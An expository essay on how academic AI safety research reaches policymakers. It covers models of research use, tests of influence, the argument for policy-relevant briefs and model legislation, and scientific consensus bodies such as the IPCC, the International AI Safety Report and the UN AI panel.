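# How academic AI safety research gains influence on policy

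## What influence on policy means and how research can reach a decision

Academic AI safety research is work by universities and non-profit institutes on how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. Only a minority of this work influences statutes, regulations, technical standards or the thinking of officials.

Political scientists who study lobbying say that an actor has influence over a decision when the actor's preferences helped cause it. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) uses this definition. It also applies to researchers, except that the cause can be a finding instead of a preference, since a finding can change what a minister decides even when the researcher has no preferred outcome. "Uptake" is a weaker term that covers any use of research by someone who makes or drafts policy, whether or not the use changed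 anything.

### Who produces the research and who uses it

The field has no agreed boundary. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category in the main research repositories, so its staff trained a machine-learning model to identify relevant articles using a very broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and notes that the count includes some false positives. The share depends heavily on which set of papers is examined. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight.

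Universities produce much of this literature. According to ETO's *AI safety*, eight of the ten organisations that published the most between 2019 and 2024 are universities or academies, led by Carnegie Mellon (646 articles) and Tsinghua (588), and the other two are companies. The smaller producers are more varied. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws on a list of safety research bodies that includes university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), companies such as Anthropic and Google, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical AI safety organisations is growing by 24% a year and their full-time staff by 21%.

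A minister signs the decision, but other people usually read the research. Civil servants write the options paper, and legislators' staff turn an idea into a clause. Standards bodies, which are committees of technical experts, write the detailed specifications that a law may refer to. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge institute, has published a list of its own contacts in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes. The list includes the UK Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence, several parliamentary committees, the European Commission and a number of United Nations bodies.

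These readers do not necessarily take in what researchers think is important. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the published reports of AI committees in US state legislatures with the research literature. The committees' discussions of risk tended to be cursory, and the risks they named only partly matched those researchers had identified.

### Three kinds of use

Much of the vocabulary for what officials do with research goes back to Carol Weiss, who spent years studying how the US government used social science. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven meanings of "use":

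- In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development and application. Weiss thought this rare in the social sciences.
- In the problem-solving model, officials agree on a goal and look to research for the means.
- In the interactive model, researchers are one voice among journalists, planners, aides and interest groups who are all trying to make sense of a problem.
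- In the political model, people have already taken sides, and research serves them as ammunition.
- In the tactical model, the findings hardly matter; an agency points to the fact that it has commissioned a study in order to deflect criticism.
- In the enlightenment model, concepts from research seep into educated opinion and change how people see an issue.
- In the last model, research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of their time and shape each other.

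Most researchers have the problem-solving model in mind when they hope for influence. Weiss was pessimistic about it because it requires many conditions to hold at once, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Somebody must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The decision must depend at least partly on information, and officials must know which information they lack. The findings must then be clear and well supported, arrive while the decision is still open, make sense to readers, and not conflict with strong political interests. She allowed that single studies sometimes change decisions directly, though usually low-level, narrow ones.

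Later writers have boiled the seven meanings down to three kinds of use. Instrumental use means that a finding or proposal directly changes a particular decision. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a candidate: according to Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, AI researchers and campaigners proposed such a body and argued for it, and the government then created one. (Belfield worked at CSER and belongs to the community he describes, so his account is an insider's.)

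Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand a problem without leading to a decision that anyone can trace to it. According to Belfield, researchers' public campaigning in 2015 helped make "safe and beneficial" AI a standard framing of the subject, which governments later worked into national principles and strategies. Weiss thought conceptual use was much more common than instrumental use. Conaway, who has worked between research and policy in education, quotes her view that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

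Legitimating use means that officials cite research to defend a decision they made for other reasons. For example, a government that has decided not to regulate AI companies for commercial reasons might announce that the evidence of harm is not yet strong enough to act on. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a similar concern in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They point out that demands for "evidence-based policy" helped delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s, and they fear the same could happen with AI. They still value evidence and want early regulation to focus on producing it.

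Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, divides the legitimating use of research into two kinds: making an organisation look competent and backing up a particular claim. In her study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission, much of the research that officials used, and probably most of it, served one of those purposes. But immigration is close to a best case for her theory, as Boswell (2008) acknowledges in *The political functions of expert knowledge*, because the subject is bitterly contested and the facts are uncertain, which gives officials plenty of room to pick evidence that suits them. She expects less legitimating use in technical fields. AI policy is both technical and contested, so we can't assume that legitimating use is as common there as in immigration policy, or as limited as she expects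 in technical fields.

### Routes from a paper to a decision

Research can travel to the people who decide in at least six ways, and a single project often uses several of them.

- Official assessment reports gather existing research for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the best-known case in AI, and its outside reviewers came from bodies such as RAND and the Royal Society as well as from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
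- Commissioned advice starts with an official who asks for it. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI brought together 52 people from universities, civil society and industry, and Belfield reports a strong indication from the responsible commissioner that EU regulation would build on their work.
- Testimony and briefings answer a question that a legislature or agency has put. CSER researchers, for instance, replied to an open call from the House of Lords with a short white paper on AI. In the United States anyone may comment on a proposed federal rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on AI policy and found that, at equal length, university commenters cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.
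- Some researchers draft legal text themselves. Rios Rojas and colleagues describe the sequence in Britain: write a briefing paper, win over parliamentarians one by one, then prepare a bill with the help of Parliament's own drafting staff.
- Others take government posts. A researcher who joins a ministry, or a body like the UK AI Security Institute, brings ideas in without leaving a document for anyone to cite, so outsiders find this route the hardest to trace.
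- Public statements work on opinion first and on officials second. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that followed a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

The Cambridge guide is useful on how to gain access to policymakers. It says much less about what happens after that, since its authors built it around six successful engagements by their own colleagues. It also sets a low bar for success. Rios Rojas and colleagues count a researcher's gaining new skills as an indicator of "policy impact", alongside the creation of a new bill.

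### Four tests of a claim of influence

The study of lobbying offers a stricter standard. Dür describes three ways of measuring influence, each with a different bias. The first is to ask insiders or observers who had influence, but their answers reflect reputations, and people have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part. The second is to compare the outcome with what each group wanted. This tends to overestimate influence, because a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its efforts. The third is to trace the steps between a group's activity and the decision. This tends to underestimate influence, because much happens in private and a gap in the documents looks like an absence of influence. Dür recommends combining methods but concedes that they will sometimes give conflicting results.

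For research, the combination comes down to four questions.

1. Did the research come first? The date that matters is the day officials made up their minds, which may be long before a bill appears.
2. Does the official text match it? An unusual number or definition that turns up in both places is better evidence than a general resemblance.
3. Do the decision-makers credit it, in a citation, a speech or an interview?
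4. Would the decision probably have been different without it?

The fourth question follows directly from the definition of influence, and the answers to the other three are evidence for answering it. The fourth is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun the decision without the paper.

An invented case shows how much answers about a paper's influence can differ. In March, a university group publishes a paper proposing a new duty for AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. In November, the government introduces a bill with a 72-hour reporting duty. The notes to the bill cite the paper, and the minister praises it in her speech. The university would very likely claim a success.

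Suppose a historian learns from the ministry's files that civil servants copied the 72-hour limit from a data-protection law, and that the minister approved it in January, before the paper came out. The bill would then have contained the same duty without the paper. The minister had a clause to defend and found professors who agreed with it, so the credit given to the paper reflects only a legitimating use.

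The files also show an influence that nobody had claimed. The January draft covered only incidents that caused actual harm. In September a different academic briefed two of the drafters on how airlines report near misses, and a week later they rewrote the definition to include them. Their emails suggest that the idea was new to them. The bill does not cite the briefing, and the minister has never heard of it. The briefing therefore fails the question about credit, but it passes the other three and is the only research in the story that changed the law.

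Boswell argues that we should expect this pattern. Officials who use research to look credible or win an argument have every reason to advertise it, while those who use it to make a policy work better gain nothing politically by naming the source. Some evidence from American rulemaking supports the first point. Tran and colleagues report an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court. Citation counts in policy documents therefore may not reflect how much the cited work changed policy.

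The four questions suit instrumental use best. When research changes how a whole ministry thinks about a problem, there may be no single text to compare and no specific decision that can be dated. Boswell and Smith (2018), in *One-way, mutually constitutive, or two autonomous spheres*, argue that most research works in this slow, cumulative way, and they doubt that anyone should reward claims about the impact of individual studies. Dür adds that campaigners of any kind who fail to get the decision they want may still have prevented a worse one, which the final text will not show.

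### Four terms from AI policy

Most proposals that AI safety researchers have put to governments use a small set of instruments. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. Lawmakers have adopted such thresholds because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for ability, and a better-designed model may do more with less computation.

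A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, testers might ask it to break into a simulated computer network and score how far it gets. A high score is fairly direct evidence of a dangerous ability, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety because more skilful testers might have got more out of the same model. A safety framework is a developer's written policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. When the instruments are used together, the threshold determines which models a law covers, evaluations measure what those models can do, and the framework commits the developer to a response.

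### Four views of what gives research influence

One view is that officials take up advice that addresses a choice they face and that they can act on. The discussion in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) partly credits the AI safety community's successes to proposals of this kind. A second view is that authority comes from agreed evidence. Joint statements such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reflect this hope, as does *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading machine-learning conference build that agreement. A third view, which Belfield applies to AI, is that governments turn to epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. The most sceptical view is that political and financial power decides which research gets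 used, whatever its quality.

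## The view that research must start from the decisions officials face

An official who has to make a recommendation needs to know which options are open, what each would cost and what would probably happen next. Research papers seldom answer those questions, because researchers mostly choose topics that interest other researchers. Often nobody works out what the findings imply for the decision. People who hold this view conclude that researchers should choose questions based on the decisions officials face and can act on.

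They also think that contact with government improves the research itself. In a debate hosted by the Carnegie Council (2019), Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, described a doctoral student who was studying American military aid. The student had worked in government, so he knew that when the United States arms Israel, officials also feel obliged to arm Egypt and Jordan. Scholars had not considered this explanation for who gets aid, and the student said he would never have thought of it from reading the literature alone.

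### Desch's argument about war and peace

Desch set out the longest historical case for the relevance view in his book *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019), which follows American research on national security from the First World War to the years after 2001. In a briefing on the book, *Are Academic Social Scientists in Thrall of a Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019), he says that academic disciplines tend to drift away from policy as they become more professional. Scholars divide the work into ever narrower pieces, while most policy questions stay broad. They put the discipline's agenda ahead of society's. They come to define science by its techniques, especially mathematics and universal models, which limits the questions they can ask. They also rank basic research above applied research because they think objectivity requires it.

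War interrupts this drift, because a threatened government asks for expertise and scholars become more willing to give up some rigour to provide it. According to *Policy Relevance and the Professoriate*, Law & Liberty's review of the book, Desch thinks that wartime scholars cross disciplinary lines more readily and use whatever methods will answer the question, even ones that can't support the firm causal claims they would like to make. When the threat recedes, they go back to writing for their peers.

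The last step in the argument is that researchers who neglect officials' problems lose influence over officials. Many of Desch's colleagues reject this step because they expect basic findings to "trickle down" to government eventually, as findings in physics reach engineers. Desch replies that they have assumed this and never shown it. He adds that the Defense Department's own studies of how natural science contributed to weapons, such as Project HINDSIGHT, are not encouraging either.

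He wants scholars to start from a problem and then choose the method, which can still be an advanced one. He also wants them to take their findings to officials themselves and to let people outside the discipline help judge academic work.

### The record from the world wars to Iraq

The best-known evidence for the drift is a count of articles published between 1906 and 2006 in the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's leading journal. The Bush School's *"Cult of the Irrelevant" with Michael C. Desch* (2019) reports that the share offering policy recommendations peaked during the Second World War and that such articles had essentially vanished by the early 1960s. The National Interest's *Are Academics Pursuing a Cult of the Irrelevant?* puts the peak just after the war and the near-disappearance in the 1970s. The Law & Liberty reviewer objects that journals have tightened their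 length limits, so scholars may have cut their recommendations and published them in magazines such as *Foreign Affairs* instead. The count also doesn't show whether officials acted on the recommendations, and they may have ignored those of the 1940s too.

Desch's second indicator is the share of academics in a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship that gives scholars a period in government. He told the Carnegie Council audience that the share was about 100% when the fellowship began in the 1960s and now averages about 30%, though he conceded that people dispute the reasons.

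The world wars fit Desch's pattern fairly well. Scholars at Yale's Institute for International Studies, whose rise and fall he recounts, wrote wartime books on what role the United States should play after the war. But war did not make every department welcome such work. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of responses to Desch that the *Texas National Security Review* published in August 2019, Jackson repeats a story from the book about Bernard Brodie, later a leading nuclear strategist. In the early 1940s, Brodie's department at Dartmouth told him that his work was not political science and that he belonged in a "department of foreign relations or some such thing".

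Project Camelot shows a different way for relevant research to fail. The US Army funded it in the mid-1960s to find out what causes revolts in developing countries and how governments could prevent them. Rohde (2007), in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*, writes that by early 1965 the scholars working between the universities and the national security state seemed close to achieving their goal. Then academics and politicians in Chile learned about the project and objected to what looked like preparation for American interference, and the Pentagon cancelled it that summer. Deitchman (1976), who took part in the government's wider effort to use social science against insurgencies, wrote an account of what his publisher calls a "fiasco". Camelot had started from a problem that officials really had, but its closeness to one government made it unacceptable in the countries it was meant to study.

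The Army ran into similar trouble after 2001 with the Human Terrain System, which attached social scientists to combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan to advise commanders on local society. Research can hardly get closer to a decision than that, but the American Anthropological Association opposed the programme in 2007, largely because people may not feel free to refuse questions from a researcher who arrives with soldiers. The Army closed the programme in 2014.

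In 2008 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, announced the Minerva Initiative, which funded academic research on security problems while scholars stayed at their universities. Desch calls the results a "mixed bag". By his count, 24% of the work it supported was policy-relevant, compared with 5% of ordinary international relations research and 38% of the articles in *International Security*, a leading journal in the field. If his coding is fair, Pentagon money led scholars to do more policy-relevant work, but a journal whose editors wanted such work had a higher share of it. The comparison is rough, since grant committees and journal editors choose from different pools. The Law & Liberty reviewer also asks why Desch picked Minerva and left out a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, which the Department of Homeland Security began funding in 2005 and whose database scholars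 and journalists often cite.

The Iraq war is an awkward case for this view. Bruce Russett, a Yale political scientist, had done much of the work on the "democratic peace", the idea that democracies rarely fight one another. In 2005 he published an article arguing that the theory did not justify invading Iraq. Desch agreed, but asked in the Carnegie Council debate where Russett had been in 2002, when the objection might have made a difference. Desch had joined more than 30 scholars in a public letter against the war that year. The letter was clear and addressed a decision the government was about to make, but by his own account it was "not even a speed bump on the road to Baghdad". The record gives decent support to the claim that war changes what scholars work on, but much less to the claim that governments act on relevant work when they get it.

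### The decision chain in AI policy

Some people in AI safety make the same complaint as Desch about their own field. In 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which produces forecasts for decision-makers, ran a competition meant to connect abstract AI safety research with how governments make decisions. Its organiser thinks most AI policy work amounts to a literature review of technical risks. Such reviews are of little use to officials, who may have 15 minutes to read and must make a recommendation within 48 hours.

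The organiser describes a typical decision in central government as a chain of eight steps:

1. Somebody identifies an issue.
2. Researchers, campaigners or companies draw attention to it with reports and events.
3. Officials start to monitor it.
4. Officials raise it with senior leaders.
5. The leaders give a steer, such as "ignore it", "keep watching" or "bring me options".
6. Officials write up the options and recommend one.
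7. A leader decides.
8. Officials draft the law, build the business case or open a consultation.

On this account, most AI safety work covers the first two steps and depends on other people for the rest. At each step, someone can misunderstand the idea or give it low priority. An outsider who delivers finished advice at step six, or a drafted law at step eight, avoids most of those risks. The organiser reports doing this with great success, but grants that someone has to do some of the early work before officials will listen.

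The competition asked people to practise step six. The Swift Centre supplied forecasts for five scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on work, and a four-page template like those officials use to advise politicians. Entrants chose a leader to advise, set out the options and recommended one. The template reflected the organiser's belief that policy consists of two predictions: what is likely to happen, and how much a given action would change that. Judges with experience in fields such as national security, energy and AI policy graded the 29 entries, one of which covered India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market. The Swift Centre said it would help the best entrants reach the relevant decision-makers.

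The competition shows that people outside government will write such briefs if someone gives them a format. It doesn't show that officials use the briefs more than ordinary papers, because it didn't compare the two. The claim that entering late in the chain works better rests on the organiser's experience, which is some evidence but comes from an unknown mix of subjects and governments.

### The Center for AI Policy's model legislation

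The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, argued that most AI governance research is too academic and abstract to have much influence, and that the field has at least three researchers for every advocate. Many proposals therefore become "orphans" that are published but never turned into a document that a politician could adopt. For example, a paper might suggest that governments could require the owners of advanced AI chips to register where the chips are. A legislator who likes the idea still needs to know which department would keep the register, how many staff that would take and which chips would count. CAIP's version would have the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect annual reports on two named models of chip.

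CAIP wrote a complete bill to regulate the most advanced AI systems through a new federal office. Congressional staff kept asking which Cabinet department would run the office. CAIP considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's main body for technical standards, but the institute's employees said that it does not regulate and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. CAIP eventually settled on a new regulatory office in the Commerce Department. It believes a literature review would not have revealed the problem, since academics rarely write about what a particular agency is willing to do.

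CAIP also discovered gaps in its knowledge while drafting legislation. It wanted to require developers to carry insurance against the harm their systems might cause, but it never found a satisfactory answer on how much. A bill has to give a figure, so CAIP couldn't simply recommend "adequate insurance" as an abstract paper might. Drafting is therefore a good way to find research questions, though an economist would be better placed than a lobbyist to answer this one.

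Congress did not enact the bill, and CAIP closed in 2025 after its funding ran out. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney had proposed a new office in the Commerce Department, as CAIP had. This match is only weak evidence that research influenced official text, because Commerce is an obvious home for such an office and CAIP does not claim that Romney got the idea from its bill. The bill's failure shows that a proposal can be specific enough to vote on and still lack votes and money, but it doesn't refute the relevance view, since most bills in Congress fail.

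### One finding written for two readers

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is only weak evidence of safety. An academic paper could support this finding with results from many models and then call for caution. The following brief, which is invented along with its figures, turns the finding into advice for a British minister.

> You need to decide by Thursday whether developers may rely on their own tests when they claim that a model cannot break into computer networks. We recommend that the AI Security Institute repeat the tests before release, which would take up to 20 working days. It would need eight more staff, at about £1 million a year. We see a 30% chance that, in the first year, it would catch a serious ability that a developer had missed. Without a second test, we put the chance of anyone catching such an ability before release at 5%. Developers will object to the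 delay.

The minister can accept or reject this proposal. The Treasury can check its cost, and a year later anyone can compare its forecast with what happened. To write it, the author had to find out who could run the tests and who would complain, details the academic paper could leave out.

But the finding also applies to the institute's tests. A minister who reads the brief quickly may conclude that a model is safe once it has passed the second test, which is the mistake the research warns against. One more sentence in the brief would fix that, but other problems are harder to fix. The brief weighs a delay for developers against a risk to the public, and the minister might not notice that this is a value judgement. The brief will also be out of date by Friday, while the general finding will still apply to the next model.

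The 20-day figure is also a problem, because no research supports it over 10 or 40. Concrete proposals need figures, and people can keep using a figure after any reason for it has gone. CAIP found an example in a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to ban autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams. The number seems to come from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls.

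### Whether scholars lost influence or found other routes

Bridget Coggins, a political scientist who has worked in both universities and policy, agrees with most of Desch's recommendations but not with his diagnosis. In the 2019 roundtable, she accepts that fewer articles now offer policy prescriptions. She argues that most articles address a small part of a larger question, and that scholars are right not to base national policy on one part before someone has combined it with the others. She adds that more scholars teach in public policy schools, and others work through non-governmental organisations or activist networks, where a study of senior officials will miss them. She suspects that Desch would have found more influence if he had surveyed congressional committee staff, the Congressional Research Service or the CIA.

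Her best point is that, to show a decline in influence, Desch would have to compare the same kinds of scholars in both periods. For the past, he follows famous individuals who advised governments, but for the present he relies heavily on surveys of ordinary scholars. Ordinary scholars probably had little influence in 1960 too, and today's equivalents of the famous advisers include Condoleezza Rice and Stephen Krasner, both academics who have held senior government posts.

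Desch had faced a version of the "changed routes" argument three months earlier, in the Carnegie Council debate. His opponent, Henry Farrell, helped edit *The Monkey Cage*, a political science blog at the *Washington Post*, and reported that over 40% of its contributors had heard from people in the policy world after publishing there. Desch answered that scholars have long overestimated their own influence, so researchers should ask officials. He had done so in a 2017 survey, and the officials rated academic blogs well below outlets such as *War on the Rocks*, where former policymakers also write. He accepted that scholars can serve audiences outside government, but he doubted that they would do better with the general public if they struggle to reach educated officials who know something about political science.

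Farrell pointed out that junior staff often forward a *Monkey Cage* piece to their superiors as a *Washington Post* article, so a senior official may use academic work without knowing it and then say in the survey that academic blogs don't matter. The same problem of credit limits what either man's data can prove, because contributors may exaggerate their influence and officials may not recognise where an idea came from. Coggins and Farrell have shown that other routes exist, but neither has measured how much they change policy.

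Dombrowski, who teaches at the US Naval War College and also took part in the roundtable, doubts that the main obstacle lies with scholars. In his experience, officials want research that supports positions they already hold. If he is right, better briefs will mainly help researchers whose conclusions officials already like.

### Choices that officials do not yet see

Someone has to notice that there is a decision to make before researchers can fit advice to it. A minister could not have asked for a four-page brief on where to set a compute threshold before someone had thought of using compute thresholds. If every researcher had worked at step six of the chain, officials would not have had that option to put in the brief.

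Officials can also overlook a subject that researchers have studied for years. Farrell described a colleague at a Washington think tank who tries to interest policymakers in research linking how a society treats women to how much conflict it experiences. The research bears directly on what these officials care about, but they ignore it because it doesn't fit the categories they use to think about security. A researcher who took her questions only from those officials would never have studied the link.

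Defenders of the relevance view can answer that work on a present decision sometimes anticipates later ones. Nicholas Spykman, one of the wartime scholars at Yale, published a book in 1942 on whether the United States should defend only its own hemisphere. Maurer, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that Spykman also looked ahead to a militarised China whose air power might one day control the western Pacific, a problem that American planners now face. Spykman saw further because he took a current policy question seriously. Still, the passage on China was no use to anyone making decisions in 1942, and an editor with a four-page limit would have cut it.

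Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, commissioned both studies of specific strategic problems and more basic research. After the Cold War, he had scholars examine long-term competition with China while many in Washington preferred to play the idea down. He said he would rather have "decent answers to the right question than great answers to irrelevant questions". Desch would agree, but Marshall could choose questions that his superiors had not yet asked. An official with 48 hours to make a recommendation can't do that, so someone else in government needs the time and budget to do so.

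## The view that rigorous evidence and scientific agreement earn authority

An official who gets a clear and timely brief still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose two professors each send a minister a good four-page brief on compute thresholds, one recommending a threshold and the other advising against it. The minister cannot tell who is right. People who put evidence and agreement first see this problem as the main obstacle to influence. They think governments will listen to researchers who can show what the field as a whole knows and how sure it is.

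Most ministers can't check a technical claim, but they can see when experts who usually disagree have signed the same statement. Agreement also makes it harder for officials to use research to justify decisions they have already made, because it is easier to find one paper that supports a decision than to find support in an assessment that all sides helped to write. Agreement also lets governments that distrust each other negotiate from the same facts.

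### Producing, summarising and agreeing on evidence

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, distinguishes three tasks. The first is producing evidence, which academics, companies and journalists all do. The second is evidence synthesis, which means systematically summarizing existing research for decision-makers. The third is forming consensus, in which experts deliberate until they generally agree on what the accumulated evidence supports.

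He thinks AI has plenty of research, a little evidence and no proper mechanism for grading that evidence. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet there is still very little public evidence on basic questions such as what people use the main AI models for. Public health specialists score studies with a system called GRADE to determine which ones can inform policy, but AI has no accepted equivalent.

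An accurate summary of a divided field may not help an official choose a policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Bommasani, some researchers favour such compute thresholds, others reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and a third group would use them only alongside other measures. An accurate literature review would describe all three positions, so an official could cite it in support of any of them. Bommasani wants the three groups to work out together which other measures might be suitable and how to weigh accuracy against ease of measurement. For instance, data on how people use a model after release may track its risks better than training compute does, but would be harder for regulators to collect.

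His other example is more persuasive, because it starts from a gap in an existing law. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Researchers have not agreed on what the state of the art is. If they agreed, regulators could use the answer immediately.

### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Bommasani takes his model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. He describes a process with roughly six steps:

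1. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau of experts then chooses the authors for their knowledge, while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
2. The authors join one of three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and the ways of limiting it.
3. Each group gathers the evidence and argues its way to agreement without voting. If the members can't agree, they may set out the competing interpretations.
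4. The authors express uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical scales. A word such as "likely" stands for a stated range of probability, so readers don't have to guess whether the authors mean 55% or 95%.
5. Outsiders review the drafts in several rounds.
6. Governments go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They can ask for different wording, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

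The last step gives the panel much of its authority, because a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it in later climate negotiations. It also slows the process. Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the assessment cycle takes six to seven years and that governments find approval increasingly difficult as climate change becomes more politicised.

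Critics have also complained since at least 2007 that the search for agreement favours expected outcomes that scientists can quantify and plays down extreme possibilities. Bommasani accepts that this could happen with AI, where experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus process might therefore be least useful for studying these risks, which are the main concern of many AI safety researchers.

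It is hard to tell how much the panel has changed policy. Bommasani links its reports to the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries, and to the Paris Agreement. But the panel's founding mandate already mentioned a possible international convention on climate, so governments had a treaty in mind before the panel reported anything. The reports may well have shaped what the treaties contained, but governments may also have wanted the reports because they were willing to negotiate.

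### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to build consensus because its attendees are experts, almost anyone in the field can take part, and policymakers know its reputation. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests three cheap pilots: a standing working group that meets through the year, a one-year track for papers that survey scientists' opinions or try to explain why results conflict, and debates on contested questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the event.

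He expects some members to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy and could limit itself to technical questions, such as which evaluations are trustworthy, leaving aside whether governments should regulate AI at all.

Bommasani also expects people to say that AI researchers are too divided. Some have predicted that AI will replace all human labour by 2027, while others expect it to be important but similar to earlier technologies. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed sharply too, and that people who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to look for it. His example is the risk from openly released models. Experts broadly agree that they should measure "marginal" risk, meaning how much such a model adds to what people could already do, even though they disagree about how large it is.

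Industry's role at the conference is a bigger difficulty. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry money, but he thinks it could handle the problem much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic. A reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, but a statement on which tests regulators should require would affect every large developer at once, and excluding everyone with ties to them would remove much of the expertise.

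### Two international assessments of AI

Two bodies already produce international assessments of AI for governments. The older one grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), credits 96 experts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired that edition and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February 2026. The second edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops subjects such as copyright and environmental damage.

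The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its mandate comes from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote that August. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes plans for a fuller one in 2027.

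The two bodies also handle disagreement differently. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) summarises the procedures for the Bletchley series, under which writers should explain where and why experts disagree and may note dissenting views. The UN panel's members affirm a "broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
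|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 summit; risks of general-purpose AI | UN General Assembly; opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
| Authors | Over 100 contributing experts under one chair (2026) | 40 members with three-year terms, serving in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
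| Control of the text | The writing team | The panel |
| Disagreement | Writers describe it and may note dissent | Members affirm broad consensus |
| Policy recommendations | None | None ("policy-relevant but non-prescriptive") |
| Timing | January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, next report for May 2027, then annual |

Neither assessment requires the line-by-line approval that the climate panel uses. AI researchers could hardly work as slowly as the panel does, and even an annual report goes out of date quickly. Writing on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model, and Bengio added a note saying that o3 had done well on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought out of reach.

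Skipping government approval also means that no government has committed itself to the findings, and scientific agreement has little influence on a government that rejects the body that produced it. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the advisory panel for the 2025 edition but is not among the 29 countries that nominated someone for 2026. The Inquirer reports that an American official named Lovelace also objected to the UN panel, saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

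Governments argued over this trade-off when they designed the UN panel. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted some government guidance of the panel's work, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he was not a neutral observer. The resolution was vague and did not say who would write the panel's rules of procedure. At the climate panel, a plenary of all member states writes them. Governments agreed more easily that the AI panel should be independent of the technology industry, although Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

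The panel's first report drew criticism within a week, including from Dignum, who had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the report plays down disagreements that the panel's mandate required it to document. They ask for calibrated language on uncertainty and a published method for settling disputes. They also note that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own models but relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave.

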